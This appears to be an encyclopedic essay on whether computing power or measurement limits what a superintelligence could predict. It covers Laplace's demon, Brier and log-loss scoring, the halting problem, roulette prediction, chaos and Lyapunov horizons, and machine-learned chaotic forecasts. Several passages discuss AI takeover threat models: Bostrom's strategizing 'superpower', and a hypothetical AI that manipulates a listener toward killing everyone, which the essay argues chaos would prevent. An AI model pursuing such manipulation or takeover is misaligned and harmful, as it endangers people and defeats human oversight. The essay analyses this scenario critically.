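# Whether computing power or measurement limits what a superintelligence could predict

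## What prediction is and what can limit it

Laplace's demon is an imagined intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and from that knowledge computes the whole future and past. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described it in 1814, in an essay published in English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902). Later writers called it a "demon". Maudlin (2025), in *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory*, traces the idea to Ruđer Bošković, who wrote of such a mind half a century before Laplace.

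People debating artificial intelligence have returned to Laplace's demon as a standard of comparison. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that still obeys the physical laws of our universe. People often assume that such a mind would have practically unbounded power, an assumption Heninger and Johnson trace partly to Laplace. If the world is as predictable as he supposed, more intelligence would keep improving predictions. Otherwise, even the most intelligent possible forecaster would predict some things little better than a competent human.

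The demon needs the exact laws of nature, exact data about the present, unlimited power of calculation, and a place outside the world it predicts. Nearly every later dispute about the limits of prediction concerns one of these. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, call the first three dynamical, observational and computational omniscience, respectively. *Strong Determinism* (2022) points out that Newton's theory of gravitation also requires velocities, which Laplace did not list among the data. A ball at a given height, for example, may be moving up or down. Laplace also never stated that the demon must be outside the world. A demon made of matter would have to hold a complete description of a universe that includes itself, and Maudlin lists the logical objections to this among his reasons why no real demon will ever exist. *Physics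 without Determinism* (2019) adds that the entire universe lacks the physical resources to run one.

Laplace did not think people could come close to matching his demon. His main example of prediction was Halley's comet. Edmond Halley announced its return decades ahead, and Alexis Clairaut then made immense calculations to correct its path for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Laplace wrote that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and that the only difference lies in our ignorance. His essay is about probability because he used probability to handle that ignorance. *Living Together* (2017) even calls the demon a straw man that Laplace set up to show why people need probabilities.

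### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast is a probability distribution, meaning a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 100%. "It will rain tomorrow" is the extreme case that puts all 100% on a single outcome. One dry day cannot show that a 70% forecast of rain was bad, so evaluators score many forecasts together.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because forecasters could have an incentive under existing schemes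 to state something other than what they believed. He added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double the modern ones. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who can't distinguish between the occasions does best by answering 30% every time, which gives a modern score of 0.21. The forecasts in his table scored just under 0.10 on the same scale.

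That constant 30% is a long-run average, which serves as a natural zero point for measuring skill. The prediction horizon is the lead time after which a forecast does no better than long-run averages. *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) defines forecastability as the largest improvement over the long-run average that any method could achieve with the available data at a given lead time. Where forecastability is close to zero, a more elaborate method can gain almost nothing. Forecastability need not decline steadily as lead time increases. In Catt's example of a monthly series with a strong yearly rhythm, the data help from one to four months ahead, are nearly useless from five to ten, and help again from eleven to thirteen. A horizon therefore depends on the quantity being forecast and the data available, so the weather and the economy do not each have a single horizon.

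### Determinism, predictability and computability

Philosophers now distinguish determinism from predictability, which Laplace's passage conflates. Determinism holds if the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Predictability concerns what somebody can work out in advance. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* relates determinism to how nature behaves and predictability to what human beings can observe, analyse and compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes the two as "simply not logically connected at all" for finite agents inside the world.

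Determinism and predictability can each occur without the other. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, the laws may fix every detail while the smallest measurement error ruins the forecast. A million tosses of a perfectly random fair coin will give between 49.8% and 50.2% heads with a probability above 99.99%, though nothing fixes any single toss. Similarly, Maudlin points out that nobody will ever know the exact microscopic state of a box of gas, yet statistical mechanics predicts its averages with near certainty. So a proof that physics is deterministic would not show that any mind could foresee an election. *Strong Determinism* uses the same example to explain that deterministic laws yield only predictions conditional on knowing the exact microscopic state of the universe.

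Calculation also has limits. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that follows a finite table of rules and writes symbols on an endless tape. A problem is computable if some Turing machine solves every instance of it in a finite number of steps. The digits of π are computable because a program can calculate any one of them in a finite number of steps, but most infinite strings of digits are not computable. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the computable strings are countable, meaning they can be numbered one, two, three and so on, whereas there are too many random strings to list this way.

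The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If some program H could always do this, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program and use H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D would then run for ever if H's answer was "stops", and stop if H's answer was "runs for ever". When given its own text, D would do the opposite of what H predicted, so H would be wrong about D. A program that is always right therefore cannot exist. Turing used a diagonal argument of this kind in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A halting oracle is an imagined device that solves the halting problem for every program, by no stated mechanism. A hypercomputer is a hypothetical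 machine that computes things no Turing machine can, for instance by consulting a halting oracle.

A hypercomputer differs from a very fast computer because it could compute functions that no Turing machine can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that if physical computers are finite versions of Turing machines, no computer we build will ever compute an uncomputable function. A more common obstacle is that a computable problem can take too much computation to solve. Chess is a finite game, and a program that played it perfectly would be easy to write but infeasible to run. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that even an artificial superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess, but it warns against making much of this, because approximate methods often perform very strongly with a small fraction of the computation. Chess programs have beaten the best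 human players for decades without solving the game.

### Splitting a forecaster's error in two

Bad data and bad reasoning call for different remedies, and information theory offers a way to tell them apart. It works with another score, log loss: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, measured in bits. An outcome that the forecaster put at 50% costs 1 bit, one at 25% costs 2 bits, and one that the forecaster ruled out altogether costs infinitely many. For any forecaster,

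$$\text{expected log loss} = H(\text{outcome} \mid \text{data}) + D(p \parallel q)$$

where p stands for the true probabilities given the data and q for the forecaster's probabilities. H is the conditional entropy, the average loss of somebody who states p exactly. This is the irreducible error. D is the divergence of the forecast from the true conditional probabilities, averaged over the data; it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The proof takes two lines: write −log q as −log p plus log(p/q), and average each part. Catt presents the identity as standard and draws the practical lesson. Better data lower the irreducible error. Better models and better computing lower the divergence, and they leave the irreducible error exactly where it was.

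Suppose a bent coin is known to land heads 70% of the time. A forecast of 70% has an average log loss of 0.7 × 0.5146 + 0.3 × 1.7370 ≈ 0.881 bits a toss, and no forecaster can do better without further data. A forecast of 50% loses exactly 1 bit, of which 0.119 was avoidable. A forecast of 90% loses 1.103 bits, so overconfidence here is worse than forecasting 50%. The Brier score also splits into an irreducible part and an avoidable part, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains. For this coin the irreducible part is 0.21, and the avoidable part is the squared gap between the stated probability and the true one. Researchers also apply the log-loss split to language models, whose training loss is a log loss on the next piece of text. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the irreducible part is the same for every model, and only the remainder can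 shrink.

"Irreducible" means irreducible given the data after the bar. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) states that the irreducible part of a score is relative to what the forecaster observes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites coin-flipping experiments in which precise control of the starting conditions, without outside interference, makes the coin land the same way each time. An observer who measured the launch closely enough would have almost no irreducible error on the same toss for which the gambler has 0.881 bits.

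Laplace had seen this too. He imagined three urns, A, B and C, one full of black balls and two full of white, and asked for the chance of drawing a black ball from C. It is one third for a person who knows only that much, one half for a person who also knows that A is white, and certainty for a person who knows that both A and B are white. Nothing in the urns differs between the three cases. (His example hides a wrinkle. Learning that A is white raises the uncertainty, from 0.918 bits to a full bit. More data lower the irreducible error on average, and a particular piece of news can still leave a forecaster less sure.)

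The divergence can be huge even when the irreducible error is almost nothing. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string that looks like noise. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the true uncertainty in the whole string is at most 256 bits, because a mind with unlimited computing power could test every seed against the start of the string and then predict the rest. An ordinary computer can't test that many seeds. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers whose computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the seed, the output of a secure generator is almost as unpredictable as real noise of the same length. Computing power would therefore be the main limit on predicting that output. Cryptographers believe that secure generators exist, but according to the paper this is still a conjecture.

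Computing power does not guarantee a small divergence either, because the model may be wrong. Frigg and colleagues imagined an apprentice of the demon who had unlimited computing power but a slightly wrong equation for the fish population of a pond. The equation was never off by more than 0.005 in one weekly step, on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran 1,024 nearby starting points forward under both the true equation and the wrong one. After four weeks the two sets of forecasts still overlapped fairly well, but after eight they barely overlapped, and the apprentice was giving high probability to things that did not happen. Another apprentice had the true equation but blurry observations, and her forecasts remained as good as her data allowed. More computing power would not have reduced either his model error or her irreducible error.

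The two parts are less cleanly separated in practice than in the formula. A forecaster doesn't know the true probabilities p, and finding the right laws takes observation as well as thought, so some of the divergence can be reduced only with more data. The formula also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Once people hear a forecast and act on it, p changes with q, and placing the demon outside the world no longer seems a harmless simplification.

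People hold four views of how well a superintelligence could predict, depending largely on where they expect the error to lie. One view is that most of the error in today's forecasts is divergence, so intelligence and computing power are the main limit and a far better mind could predict much further ahead. A second, which Heninger and Johnson defend, is that measurement is the limit, because instruments always miss something and chaos magnifies whatever they miss. A third is that no predictor inside the world can be complete, however powerful. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) supports this view with two impossibility results known as the "Laplace's demon theorems". The fourth is that foresight matters less than control, because an agent that can watch events, respond quickly and change their course has little need to predict them far in advance.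 *Facing Complexity* (2011) draws a similar contrast between prediction and adaptation.

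## The view that intelligence and computing power are the main limit

In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrated how much more a better mind might learn from the same data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim one at a time, once a second. Researchers read the changes as binary digits, which over a month and a half form a grid of about four million bits. Two more grids follow at ten-year intervals. The researchers work out that each grid is a flat picture of a five-dimensional space, and they infer from the later grids how objects in that space move. By the time the senders try to teach them the word "rock", the researchers already know much of the physics of the senders' universe. The researchers represent a fast AI studying the world of slower humans, who are represented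 by the senders.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". Three frames are the fewest that can reveal an acceleration. He accepts that there is a limit, since one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but the limit is high. Twenty fully informative bits can single out one hypothesis among a million equally likely ones. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, briefly makes the same argument, that a limit need not be low.

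The claim about the apple drew a long rebuttal from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. A webcam would record the apples falling without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's law that masses attract. Henry Cavendish needed a special balance, a 160 kg ball and a cage to keep out draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton included a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which a film of an apple can't show. After 2,000 frames, another frame adds almost nothing. The sample pictures titotal used, of an apple and some grass, came from graphics software that contains no law of gravitation.

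Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than this suggests. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses under consideration, and a mind could come up with it by thought alone. Ranking it above rival theories requires observations that the theories predict differently. A forecaster needs that ranking, so titotal has the better argument on this point.

Yudkowsky's later work gives experiments more weight. He and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the book's website, they compare a fast mind to a shopper who spends two hours travelling on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster cuts the trip from 3 hours to only 1.2, because the hour in the shop remains. Waiting for experiments is like that hour, but they argue that a better reasoner can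 shorten the wait by choosing faster tests, running many at once, or finding the answer in old data. They give the example that careful thinkers could tell from Mercury's known orbit that Einstein was right, before the eclipse observations of 1919. They conclude that the need for data will slow an AI, though much less than people expect. The Einstein example supports them only in part, because astronomers had already collected the right kind of data.

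In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described several "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is strategizing, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes as the skill of achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. This skill involves prediction, because a planner has to anticipate how events will unfold and how opponents will respond. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala treats intelligence itself as a kind of prediction. On this view, an agent is more intelligent if it needs fewer observations to learn which of its actions will bring the most reward.

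### Information that people leave unused

A more general argument underlies these claims. People leave much of the available information unused, and things that looked like noise have often turned out to have structure. Nothing suggests that humans have found most of the world's regularities, so a much better mind should find many more of them and predict better as a result.

The best evidence of unused information comes from a century of comparisons between experts and simple formulas. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job, and added up the points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points reoffended, against 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his formula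 with two prison psychiatrists on a sample of 1,000 men. Of the men the formula marked as safe to release, 86% kept their parole, against 85% and 80% for the two psychiatrists respectively. Of the men it marked as likely violators, 51% violated parole, against 30% and 51%. The formula roughly equalled the better psychiatrist on each measure, while neither psychiatrist did so on both. It also classified every man, whereas the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain.

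The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered studies comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) and found that the formula almost always equaled or outperformed the expert. The philosophers Bishop and Trout point out that the experts always had at least as much information as the formulas, and often more. Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of formulas at about 10% in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in fewer than 6%, by Recht's account.

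These results show that trained people often combine evidence badly, but they are less informative about what a superintelligence could add. Recht explains that formulas win almost by definition under Meehl's rules. If the future resembles the past and scores are averaged over many cases, the best forecast for people with identical records is the past frequency for that group. An expert can beat that frequency only by noticing something outside the record. In Meehl's example, a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but the expert knows that he has just broken his leg. Once a formula gives the right frequency for each group, the remaining error cannot be reduced using the same records.

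Superforecasters, people whose probability forecasts have proved unusually accurate, are a second case. They emerged from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose participants could all read the same public news. Sotala reports that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. One question was whether tests would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Working from public information, a superforecaster first read up on whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years. He then listed the ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by Palestinian rivals and contamination after death, and noticed that a positive result from either of two laboratories would be enough.

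Sotala argues that an AI could extend the superforecasters' advantage much further. People's mental simulations seem to handle about three causal factors at a time, while computer models can contain thousands of variables. Superforecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors than their rivals, so considering even a few more might improve forecasts a lot. But this argument extrapolates from differences between humans, and a threefold gain in lead time over ordinary participants doesn't show that another threefold gain is possible.

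### Roulette

Roulette is the standard example of apparent noise that turned out to have structure. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré used a spinning wheel to illustrate how an outcome can depend on differences too small to measure. He was thinking of the initial push. But casinos traditionally accept bets for a while after the croupier has launched the ball, and by then a gambler can measure its motion. The ball circles the rim, slows at a nearly constant rate, and leaves the rim at a speed that is the same on every spin of a level wheel. The time until it leaves is

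$$t = \frac{\omega_0 - \omega_c}{d}, \qquad \omega_c = \sqrt{\frac{g}{r}\tan\alpha}$$

where ω₀ is the ball's present angular speed, d is the rate at which it slows, g is the acceleration due to gravity, r is the radius of the rim and α is the slope of the surface below it. The numbered wheel turns steadily underneath, so the gambler can also calculate which pockets will be below the ball when it drops. After that the ball hits metal deflectors and bounces between pockets, which scatters the result.

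The mathematician Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a device to predict roulette in 1960 and 1961. *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* (Thorp, 1998) describes a twelve-transistor machine the size of a cigarette packet. The wearer timed the ball and wheel with switches under his big toes, and a musical tone in the bettor's ear indicated the best eighth of the wheel to bet on. The expected gain was about 44%. The predictions worked equally well in Las Vegas with ten-cent bets, but the wires to the earpiece kept breaking, and the pair never bet seriously.

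A 44% gain requires very little foresight. A winning bet on one number pays 35 to 1, so the chosen number needs only a 4% chance of winning, compared with 2.6% for a random bet on an American wheel with 38 pockets. This helps the case for intelligence in one respect, because a slight improvement in prediction can earn a great deal for someone who can bet repeatedly.

The modern evidence is weaker than its headline figure suggests. In *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, Small and Tse (2012) reported an expected return of at least 18%, compared with −2.7% for random bets on a European wheel. The figure comes from 22 spins timed by hand, in which they picked the correct half of the wheel 13 times. Random guessing would do that well almost 15% of the time, and two fewer correct picks would have reduced the return to zero. They then filmed 700 spins with a camera above the wheel. The ball landed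 in the predicted pocket more often than chance would explain, but the results for 30 of the 37 pockets were within the range expected of a random process. Small and Tse call the margin for profit "quite slim".

Predicting roulette also required both a new measurement and a calculation. Richard Epstein, another mathematician, could predict which half of a private wheel the ball would land in, but lacked the computing power to do it in real time. Thorp and Shannon's device gave its answer as soon as they pressed the switch for the last time, so a faster computer would not have helped them. They improved their timing instead, using a strobe light to see how early or late they had pressed, and cut the typical error from about 0.03 to 0.01 seconds. Thorp notes that casinos have a perfect defence, which is to forbid bets after the launch. The gambler must then bet before he can take his measurements,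 however much computing power he has.

### How much regularity remains

Critics of the view argue that extra intelligence eventually brings little benefit, because looking further ahead means following exponentially more possibilities. Sotala answers that even if prediction has limits, humans may be far from reaching them.

Another reply is that the argument from chaos would also rule out things humans have already done. The argument is that plans depend on prediction, and chaotic systems are unpredictable and everywhere, so a superintelligence could not plan well enough to outwit humanity. The same premises would show that people cannot plan well enough to build cities or send probes to Saturn. People do these things by relying on the predictable parts of the world and controlling some of the rest. To show that a superintelligence would gain little, a critic must also claim that humans have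 already found nearly all the useful regularities, which is hard to defend for anyone who expects human science to keep advancing.

The reply works only against sweeping arguments. Human success elsewhere doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that more intelligence would barely help with some predictions. The lack of evidence that people have found most regularities also doesn't show how many remain in a given field.

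Poor performance by experts doesn't settle that either. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, astronomers and chess masters perform well, and parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. Shanteau attributes much of the difference to feedback. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. Where feedback is poor, the data may contain patterns that nobody has had the chance to learn, and a better mind could find them. But the data may instead contain few patterns, and then a better mind would do no better. The experts' record would look much the same in either case.

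Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a field, stock trading, where people have found most of the patterns they can. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they point out that anyone who usually knew better than the stock market could become enormously rich very quickly. Since nobody does, they infer that almost nobody knows much better than the market about most share prices. This inference is about human traders, and a superintelligence might still find patterns they have missed. But thousands of well-paid people have already looked for such patterns, whereas hardly anyone had timed a roulette ball before Thorp.

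## The view that measurement is the main limit: chaos and initial conditions

Thorp needed a measurement before he could calculate, and on the second view measurement limits prediction far beyond the casino. Poincaré (1908), in *Chance*, accepted that a mind like Laplace's demon would win every game of chance. But people can know the present state of the world only approximately, even if they know every law of nature. Often that is good enough, because a small error at the start leaves a small error at the end, but sometimes the error becomes large. A cone balanced on its point falls in a direction that depends on the slightest tilt or breath of air. Meteorologists can see that a cyclone will form somewhere, but a difference of a tenth of a degree at one point changes which districts it hits.

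How far ahead anyone can predict depends on how measurement errors grow. Poincaré considered asteroids whose daily motion round the Sun differs by a thousandth of a second of arc. The gap between them grows in proportion to time, reaching one second of arc after three years, a degree after ten thousand years and a full circle after three or four million. An astronomer who measured the motion a thousand times more precisely could therefore predict a thousand times further ahead. But in a gas, each collision multiplies any deviation in a molecule's path by some large number A, so n collisions multiply it by Aⁿ. If A is 1,000, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only one collision.

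### Lorenz's equations and the prediction horizon

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) that errors can grow like this in a system far simpler than a gas. He studied three short equations describing the strength of circulation and the temperature in a layer of fluid with a warm base and a cool top. His computer took about a second to calculate each step. For about 1,650 steps, the flow mostly oscillated, with the oscillations slowly growing. It then reversed direction at irregular intervals, with no repeating pattern.

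Lorenz also argued that nearby paths must separate in any system that stays within fixed bounds and never repeats itself. Such a system must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow its earlier path forever, and so would repeat itself. He concluded that no method could predict the distant future of such a system without exact knowledge of the present. He left open how far ahead that was for the atmosphere, writing that it could be a few days or a few centuries.

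In Lorenz's model, each peak of one variable largely determined the next. He approximated this relation with a rule for numbers between 0 and 1: double any number below ½, and replace any number x above ½ with 2 − 2x. The rule doubles a small error ε at every step, so it grows to 2ᵏε after k steps. If a forecaster knows the starting number to one part in a million, the forecast is useless after about 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Knowing it to one part in a trillion extends the forecast to about 40 steps.

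For a system that changes continuously, a small initial error δ₀ grows after time t to

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It is an average, since errors grow faster from some states than from others. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a tolerance Δ, then setting δ(T) = Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

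$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ = (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 per day. Measuring ten times more accurately adds (ln 10)/λ ≈ 6.6 days to the horizon, and measuring a thousand times more accurately adds 20. A forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the tolerance can predict 20 days ahead, but predicting 40 days ahead requires an initial error of a millionth of the tolerance. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. The formula assumes that tiny errors grow at the same rate as larger ones. If they grow faster, the horizon may stay finite however good the instruments are.

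*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives an example in which each number is the square of the last, minus 1.9. With an error of 10⁻¹⁰ in the starting value, the forecast lasts 49 steps. Making the error a million times smaller extends this to 74. Even reducing the error to about 10⁻³⁵, which in metres is roughly the smallest meaningful length in current physics, makes the forecast last only about three times as long as the original 49 steps. For one case of three bodies moving under gravity, the same reduction in error lengthened the forecast from about half an hour to nearly three hours.

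The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. But its comparison starts from a precision of one atom's width, which human forecasters rarely have. If the trend in its example also holds for larger errors, someone who measured to the nearest millimetre would predict about 20 steps ahead, and measuring to an atom's width would more than double that.

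### Where computing power enters

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to speed up much of science but lists chaos among the obstacles that intelligence will not remove. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he writes that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict "only marginally further ahead" in a chaotic system than people and computers can today. He explains that small errors compound, so an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little, and measurement error may reduce even that gain.

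Computing power matters because calculations introduce their own errors. Computers round numbers, and a fluid simulation divides space into boxes and misses whatever happens inside them. The equations may also be slightly wrong, as in Frigg and colleagues' fish pond example. Chaos amplifies all these errors just as it amplifies measurement errors, and the earliest ones matter most because they have the most time to grow. So δ₀ is roughly the measurement error plus a computing error.

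Suppose again that errors double every two days. If the computing error is nine times the measurement error, removing it cuts the total error to a tenth and extends the forecast by 6.6 days. If the two are equal, removing it adds two days. If the computing error is a tenth of the measurement error, removing it adds less than seven hours. Once the computing error is that small, only better measurements can extend the forecast much.

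Some computing errors take much less computing power to reduce than others. Adding one binary digit to every number halves the rounding error, which extends the forecast by one doubling time. Shrinking the boxes takes far more computing. Halving their width requires eight times as many boxes and usually twice as many time steps, so about sixteen times as much computing. If this halves the error, a million times more computing power allows five halvings and adds ten days to the forecast.

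Simulations of chaotic systems also remain useful despite rounding errors. *How chaotic is chaos?* explains that a computed path stays very close to a true path of the system that starts from slightly different values. The computed path therefore shows realistically how such a system behaves, even when it is a poor forecast of where a particular system will be.

### Pinball and planets

Heninger (2023) applied the argument to a simplified game of pinball. Three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The ball rolls without friction and bounces perfectly. Let b be the distance by which the ball's line of travel misses the centre of a disc, and θ the angle between that line and a line from the centre to the point of impact. Then b = R sin θ, so a small error db in the ball's path changes the angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The bounce doubles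 this, and two slightly different paths leave the disc at an angle of 2dθ to each other. By the time they reach the next disc, the distance between them is at least

$$2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\geq\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db = 5\,db$$

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit or miss the next one. With a camera accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre, the forecast would last nearly five bounces, so making the measurement 100,000 times more precise adds only about seven bounces.

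Heninger concludes that no intelligence could ever predict more than 12 bounces, partly because the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics rules out better than atomic precision. This overstates the quantum limit, because for an 80-gram steel ball the principle allows precision roughly ten million times finer than the width of an atom. Atomic precision is a more sensible practical limit, since the surfaces of the ball and discs are uneven on that scale. The mistake barely affects the argument, though, because ten million times more precision would add only ten bounces.

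The same formula applies to the planets, but the errors grow far more slowly. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System Stable?*, explains that the planets move chaotically, so their paths can't be predicted accurately beyond a few tens of millions of years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to only 150 metres after 10 million years, but after 100 million years it reaches 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun. Measuring the position ten times more accurately adds about 10 million years to the forecast. The Lyapunov time (1/λ), in which errors grow about 2.7 times, is around 5 million years.

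A forecaster therefore can't tell how soon prediction will fail just from knowing that a system is chaotic. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, the research group behind Heninger's work, gives a Lyapunov time of typically less than a second for chaos in neurons and probably at least 100,000 years for the churning of the Earth's mantle. The solar system is also chaotic, but this makes no practical difference for predicting where Mars will be next century.

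Sometimes measurements are too imprecise even to show whether a system is chaotic. In his simulations, Laskar found chaos among the inner planets but not the outer ones, whereas Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom found it among the outer planets too. *Are numerical theories irreplaceable?* (2017) reports a later finding by Wayne Hayes that simulations of the outer planets can be chaotic or not, depending on which starting positions the researcher chooses within the observational error.

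### From chaos to a limit on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson use these facts to argue that superintelligence would not be omniscient. Instruments have finite precision, people have tested theories only under certain conditions, and outside forces disturb every system. Better technology can reduce some of this uncertainty, but thermal and quantum noise remain. Chaos amplifies the remaining uncertainty until the forecast fails. They infer that intelligence has diminishing returns in any chaotic system, and that some tasks have a "low ceiling" that more thought cannot raise.

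AI Impacts compares three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so greater intelligence would give no advantage. Chess left plenty of room to improve on human play, as computers have shown. In pinball, nobody can plan a move if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns, although a machine might react faster or avoid the most chaotic parts of the table.

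The argument works well against some stories about superintelligence. In one, an AI makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends with the AI in a position to kill everyone. Such a chain would almost certainly pass through something chaotic, so the AI could not foresee the result. Heninger and Johnson also think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) accepts that people can predict some human behaviour long in advance.

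The inference from chaos to a low ceiling on prediction is weaker. In every chaotic system, the length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, but a few extra days or bounces may be worth a great deal. A critic quoted in *You can't predict a game of pinball* also objects that an unpredictable ball doesn't prove a ceiling on a player's skill. Measurement is the main limit only for forecasters whose models are already nearly perfect, and experiments can partly settle whether today's forecasters are close to that point.

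### Forecasts that machines learn from data

Lorenz pointed out that someone who had never seen his equations could still forecast his fluid from a graph of past peaks. Researchers now use machine learning to do this for many chaotic systems, and they usually measure the forecast horizon in Lyapunov times to compare fast systems with slow ones. In 2018 Pathak and colleagues used reservoir computers, which pass data through a fixed random network and train only the final layer. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) credits the team with forecasts 5 to 8 Lyapunov times ahead, much further than traditional methods had reached.

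In *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*, Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simulated chaotic systems. The best forecasts lasted 14 Lyapunov times on average, and one lasted about 22. Gilpin reports that a 1991 forecasting competition aimed for about 1, that researchers typically achieved about 5 before large machine-learning models became common, and that recent studies of single systems reached about 10. The most accurate methods were large neural networks designed for general sequences of data, with no built-in knowledge of physics. Methods with some built-in physics did better when data were scarce.

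These results are consistent with the horizon formula. Over 14 Lyapunov times an error grows by a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so a forecast can last that long if its initial error is about a millionth of the tolerance. Such precision is possible because the data came from simulations, not instruments. *Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) applies the same formula to trained models, replacing δ₀ with the model's error on a single step.

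The models could still be improved. With the exact equations and numbers accurate to 16 digits, a computer could follow a typical simulation for about 37 Lyapunov times, since ln 10¹⁶ ≈ 37. Most of the gap between 14 and 37 is therefore model error, which more data or a better method could reduce. Gilpin also found that, at long range, a system's Lyapunov exponent was only weakly related to how well the best models did. He suggests that the models may not yet be good enough for chaos to limit them, or that other properties of the systems matter as well.

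With real instruments, measurement would become the limit much sooner. If their error is a thousandth of the error the forecast can tolerate, even a perfect model can predict only about 7 Lyapunov times ahead, though combining many past measurements would help somewhat. So Gilpin's experiment shows that better learning can greatly extend forecasts of chaos when the data are almost perfect, which is the most favourable case for intelligence.

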